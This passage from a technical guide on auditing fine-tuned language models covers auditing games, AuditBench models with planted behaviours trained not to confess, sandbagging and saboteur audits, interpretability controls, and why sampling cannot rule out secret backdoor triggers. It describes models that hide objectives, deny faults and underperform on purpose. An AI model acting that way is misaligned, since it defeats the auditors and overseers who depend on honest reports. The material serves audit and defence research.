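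A developer's own documents can provide a weaker check. Only 43% of Qwen's extreme conversations were in English, compared with 59% for OLMo and 63% for Llama, and Qwen's technical report describes a technique for transferring skills between languages. The report also mentions giving less weight to e-commerce content, which might explain why marketing was less prominent. But the researchers made these connections after seeing the results, and a long report offers many chances for a match. Their finding about Chinese political ideology has much less support, since the Chinese word for "socialism" appears in 15 of Qwen's extremes, compared with 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's.

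### Auditing games

Testing the method on planted-behaviour models can show how many behaviours it missed, because their developers know what they planted. A rehearsal on OLMo can't show this, since nobody has a complete list of what OLMo learned.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model that it had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to hide this objective. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data, and reports that the team without data failed. This result is discouraging for auditors of open-weight models, but it is only one failure. The Google DeepMind account also doesn't cover which teams could inspect the model's internals,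 so it doesn't separate the effect of having the data from that of having the weights.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents replayed the game. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning, but an outsider would have only the interpretability tools. Anthropic also developed the agents on this same game, so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new model. However, Anthropic later trained natural-language autoencoders on generic text alone, and they revealed a hidden objective of this kind.

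One game is little evidence of how well a method works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything that Anthropic researchers do. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it.

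Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, because many confessed readily. Before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The more effective of two training methods, which penalised confessions directly, reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools all had a helper model write varied prompts to draw text out of the target:

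| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text without chat markers | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |

These results are encouraging for someone without the training data, because the best tools need only the model's own text. *Magpie* collected conversations by having a model write the user's side. When the model that praises Anthropic researchers was used this way, it produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic, which gave the agent the condition it needed to test. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two versions with the weaker training against confession, and in 14 of 16 on the other. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped with this behaviour.

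Those internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for conversation-trained ones. An auditor who had practiced only on the easiest models would therefore overestimate the tools.

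A tool can score low even when it finds relevant evidence. On a model that faked solutions to coding tests, an SAE turned up latents for the format of programming competitions, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A person or a more capable agent might have done better with the same evidence.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned from fine-tuning, reports a higher score on the same benchmark. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best one that uses the model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for continuing raw text, so the advantage over simple prompting may be very small.

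Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so success rates on the benchmark don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Auditing games that include harmless models can measure this, and their results vary. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors couldn't reliably distinguish models trained to hide their abilities from harmless models with distracting habits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. Those saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their behaviour, which probably explains much of the difference. The second study also included only two harmless models, and an auditor who wrongly accused 30% of such models would still clear both about half the time.

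### How far planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Planted behaviours are often easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually fine-tune on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that an auditor did about as well when researchers compared each planted-behaviour model with the earlier pretrained model as when they compared it with the chat model it came from. The difference from the pretrained model also contained all of the developer's chat training, yet the small amount of narrow training at the end had left a stronger trace. A behaviour that comes from a few examples in a large, varied dataset is unlikely to leave such a strong trace.

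AuditBench's conversation-trained models are somewhat more realistic because half of their 6,000 training conversations were ordinary. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, mixing in ordinary text at that ratio hid most of the readable traces. This may partly explain why AuditBench's internal tools helped with document-trained models but hardly at all with conversation-trained ones, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

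Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their game let one team train models directly to fool the other, which is closer to what a malicious developer would do than to what happens by accident in training. A model that had worked out for itself when to hide its abilities might reveal this in its written reasoning, but a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it.

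A planted behaviour may also be weak or missing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B before using them. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the ordinary Qwen model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. If an auditor found nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour was weak or absent.

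Audit scores depend partly on the quality of the test model. *How to train your model organism* planted biases in models that give clinical answers, and found that an auditor was much more successful with models that stated their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). If two tools were tested on models that differed in this way, the difference in their scores would therefore mostly reflect the models.

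*Pando* (2026) avoids some of these problems by fine-tuning models to follow exact decision rules. Each model receives ten named fields, as on an application form, and answers yes or no according to its rule. The auditor has to predict the model's answers to new forms. Because the researchers know which fields the rule uses, they can check whether a tool picks out those fields or just responds to the text on the form.

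*Pando* argues that a method that struggles in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This argument is reasonable for methods that try to recover how a model decides, but less so for methods that look for topics. A topic-based method could miss a rule about which fields matter, because the rule has no characteristic vocabulary, but still detect a habit of recommending one company, because the company's name might appear at the top of a list of decoded words.

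A tool's success on planted behaviours is harder to generalise from. Karvonen and colleagues, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, say it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones, and the tools didn't help in their own tests on natural behaviour. A detection rate measured on models with planted behaviours is most useful when those models were trained similarly to the model under audit. If the auditor has the base model, the best option is to train new test models from it, mixing plenty of ordinary data into the training and confirming that the planted behaviour is present before trying to detect it.

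### Controls on the finding itself

An auditor should check whether a finding could have arisen even if the model had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this for SAEs. They replaced all the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each matrix, and trained SAEs on the randomized models. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, and scored how well each description predicted which tokens activate the latent.

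For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise for each token, so that a word had a different input vector each time it appeared. The trained and random scores probably overlapped because even a random network preserves the identity of each word, which is enough for an SAE to learn a latent for "river". In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

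The random model's latents were simpler, however. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

H = −Σ qₜ log₂ qₜ

where qₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest passages. H is 0 for a latent that fires on only one token, and 3 for one that fires equally on eight. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, which is what one would expect if latents there represent more abstract ideas. In the random versions, it stayed low. High entropy alone is no proof of abstraction, since the model fed with noise had high entropy throughout, but high entropy together with an accurate description is better evidence than either one.

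An auditor with a model's weights can randomise a copy and repeat the analysis on it without needing the training data. If the same finding appears in the random copy, it reflects the input text or the architecture. If the finding disappears, it depends on training, but not necessarily on the training the auditor cares about. For a claim about fine-tuning, the base model is a more relevant control, and a copy fine-tuned on harmless data is better still.

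The next control is to repeat the analysis on a second substitute dataset, ideally of a different kind. The Pile and FineWeb both draw on Common Crawl, so agreement between them is weak evidence about chats. If a latent's label changes with the dataset, as happened with BERT's neurons, the auditor should either find a description that fits both datasets or limit the claim to one of them. If the latent never fires on the second dataset, the auditor should first check whether the topic appears there, because a latent for Polish inheritance law won't fire on English recipes even if its label is accurate.

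Repeating an analysis with a second random seed is useful only for tools that start from random numbers, such as SAEs, crosscoders and trained explainers. Computing the singular vectors of a weight difference involves no seed. As many as two-thirds of an SAE's latents can change with the seed, so a finding that rests on a single latent needs to be checked with a second seed.

These controls show whether a pattern is real, but not whether it affects what the model does. To test that, the auditor has to change the model's activations and measure the effect on its behaviour. Erasing a direction shows whether the behaviour depends on it, while adding the direction shows whether it can produce the behaviour.

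Either result needs a baseline, because almost any change to a model's activations has some effect. As their baseline, Minder and colleagues used 64 directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. They decided against replacing activations along random vectors because many random directions hardly affect later layers, so nearly any real direction would look important by comparison. In two of their three models, the baseline effects were close to zero, so the much larger effects of the direction under study were convincing. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the baseline effects were high, and they couldn't tell whether the direction's effect on ordinary text was unusual.

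Strengthening a direction can also create behaviour that the model doesn't otherwise have. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, they often got confessions to faults that nobody had planted. The agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. An auditor who gets a confession this way should check whether the unaltered model also shows the behaviour.

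### What a null result means

Often an audit finds nothing. How much that rules out depends on how much text the auditor examined and where it came from. The formula for missing a rare behaviour in a model's own samples also works for conversations. The largest rate p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which n independent conversations would all miss the behaviour 5% of the time:

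(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For n = 30,000, the upper bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. A product with a million conversations a day could show the behaviour 100 times a day without exceeding that rate.

The formula assumes that the auditor would recognise every case. If a detector catches only a fraction r of them, the bound becomes 3/(rn). One of WeightWatch's average detection rates on fully fine-tuned models was 56%. At that rate, the bound for 30,000 conversations is only about 1 in 5,600. The auditor does not know r for an unknown behaviour, so they have to use a rate measured on models with planted behaviours.

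The conversations must also be independent. Zhong and Raghunathan kept only a third of their sample of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, after noticing that some nearby conversations were redundant. If 30,000 conversations are really 10,000 repeated three times, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

Even with a perfect detector and independent samples, a bound on how often a behaviour appears applies only to the kind of text sampled. For example, sampling English chats doesn't establish a bound for Polish legal questions.

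For a secret trigger, the result is no evidence at all. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in one ordinary conversation in a trillion. A backdoored model then shows nothing unusual in 30,000 conversations with probability

(1 − 10⁻¹²)^30,000 ≈ 0.99999997

The test never finds anything in a clean model and almost never does in a backdoored one, so finding nothing barely helps the auditor tell them apart. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor before the test should still put it at about 1% afterwards. The bound of 1 in 10,000 is correct for ordinary conversations, but an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt.

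### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a company wants to use a fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights to answer legal questions in Polish. The developer names the public chat model it fine-tuned but does not publish the fine-tuning data. The company audits the model to find out whether fine-tuning added anything undesirable, such as a tendency to recommend a particular law firm.

1. The auditor records the model's version and the date and source of the download, keeps a copy, and notes the software and hardware, as Michaelov and colleagues recommend. The auditor also checks that the weight difference is about as large as in other fine-tuned versions of the same base. A developer could defeat WeightWatch by shuffling the order of the numbers in the model's activations, but Zhong and Raghunathan note that this would make the difference abnormally large. This step supports the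 claim that the file really descends from the stated base model.

2. The auditor rehearses every later step on OLMo and on new models made from the same base. Some learn to favour an invented law firm from examples mixed with ordinary legal conversations, and others learn only from the ordinary conversations. The results give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for this kind of training.

3. To find leads, the auditor decodes the strongest directions of the weight difference into words, runs Diff Mining on Polish legal text, Polish news and English chats, and has the model write users' questions. A recurring name or subject would support the claim that fine-tuning changed how the model handles it. It wouldn't show what the training data contained.

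4. The auditor writes new questions about each lead, puts them to both models, and has someone grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A difference would support a claim about behaviour on questions of this kind. This step matters most to the company, and it requires no interpretability.

5. If the behaviour is real, the auditor looks for a direction behind it, repeats the search on a second dataset, and erases the direction in the fine-tuned model alongside a set of matched baseline directions. A clearly larger effect than the baseline's would support the claim that the behaviour depends partly on this direction.

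6. To look for triggers, the auditor collects candidate strings from the weight difference and from text the model has memorised, then adds each one to ordinary and harmful requests. If nothing changes, the auditor can clear only those strings in those requests.

7. For behaviours that never appeared, the auditor counts the independent conversations examined, estimates the detector's catch rate from the rehearsal, and calculates the upper bound.

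The report should name the substitute text next to each claim that depends on it, so that readers don't mistake a result about public chats for one about the model in general. The sample wording below uses letters in place of results.

> The developer has not released the fine-tuning data, so we used N public conversations from WildChat, M Polish court decisions, and K questions written by the model. On Q new questions about choosing a lawyer, the fine-tuned model recommended firm F in A answers and the base model in B. Erasing one direction in layer L lowered A to C, while erasing matched baseline directions left it between D and E. We do not know which training examples led to this behaviour, or whether the developer intended it. We found no case of behaviour G in the N public conversations. In our rehearsal, the detector caught a fraction R of planted cases. If it does as well here, G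 occurs in fewer than 3/(R × N) of such conversations, at 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to Polish legal questions, which we did not sample for G. None of the T possible triggers listed in the appendix changed the model's answers, but we cannot rule out others.
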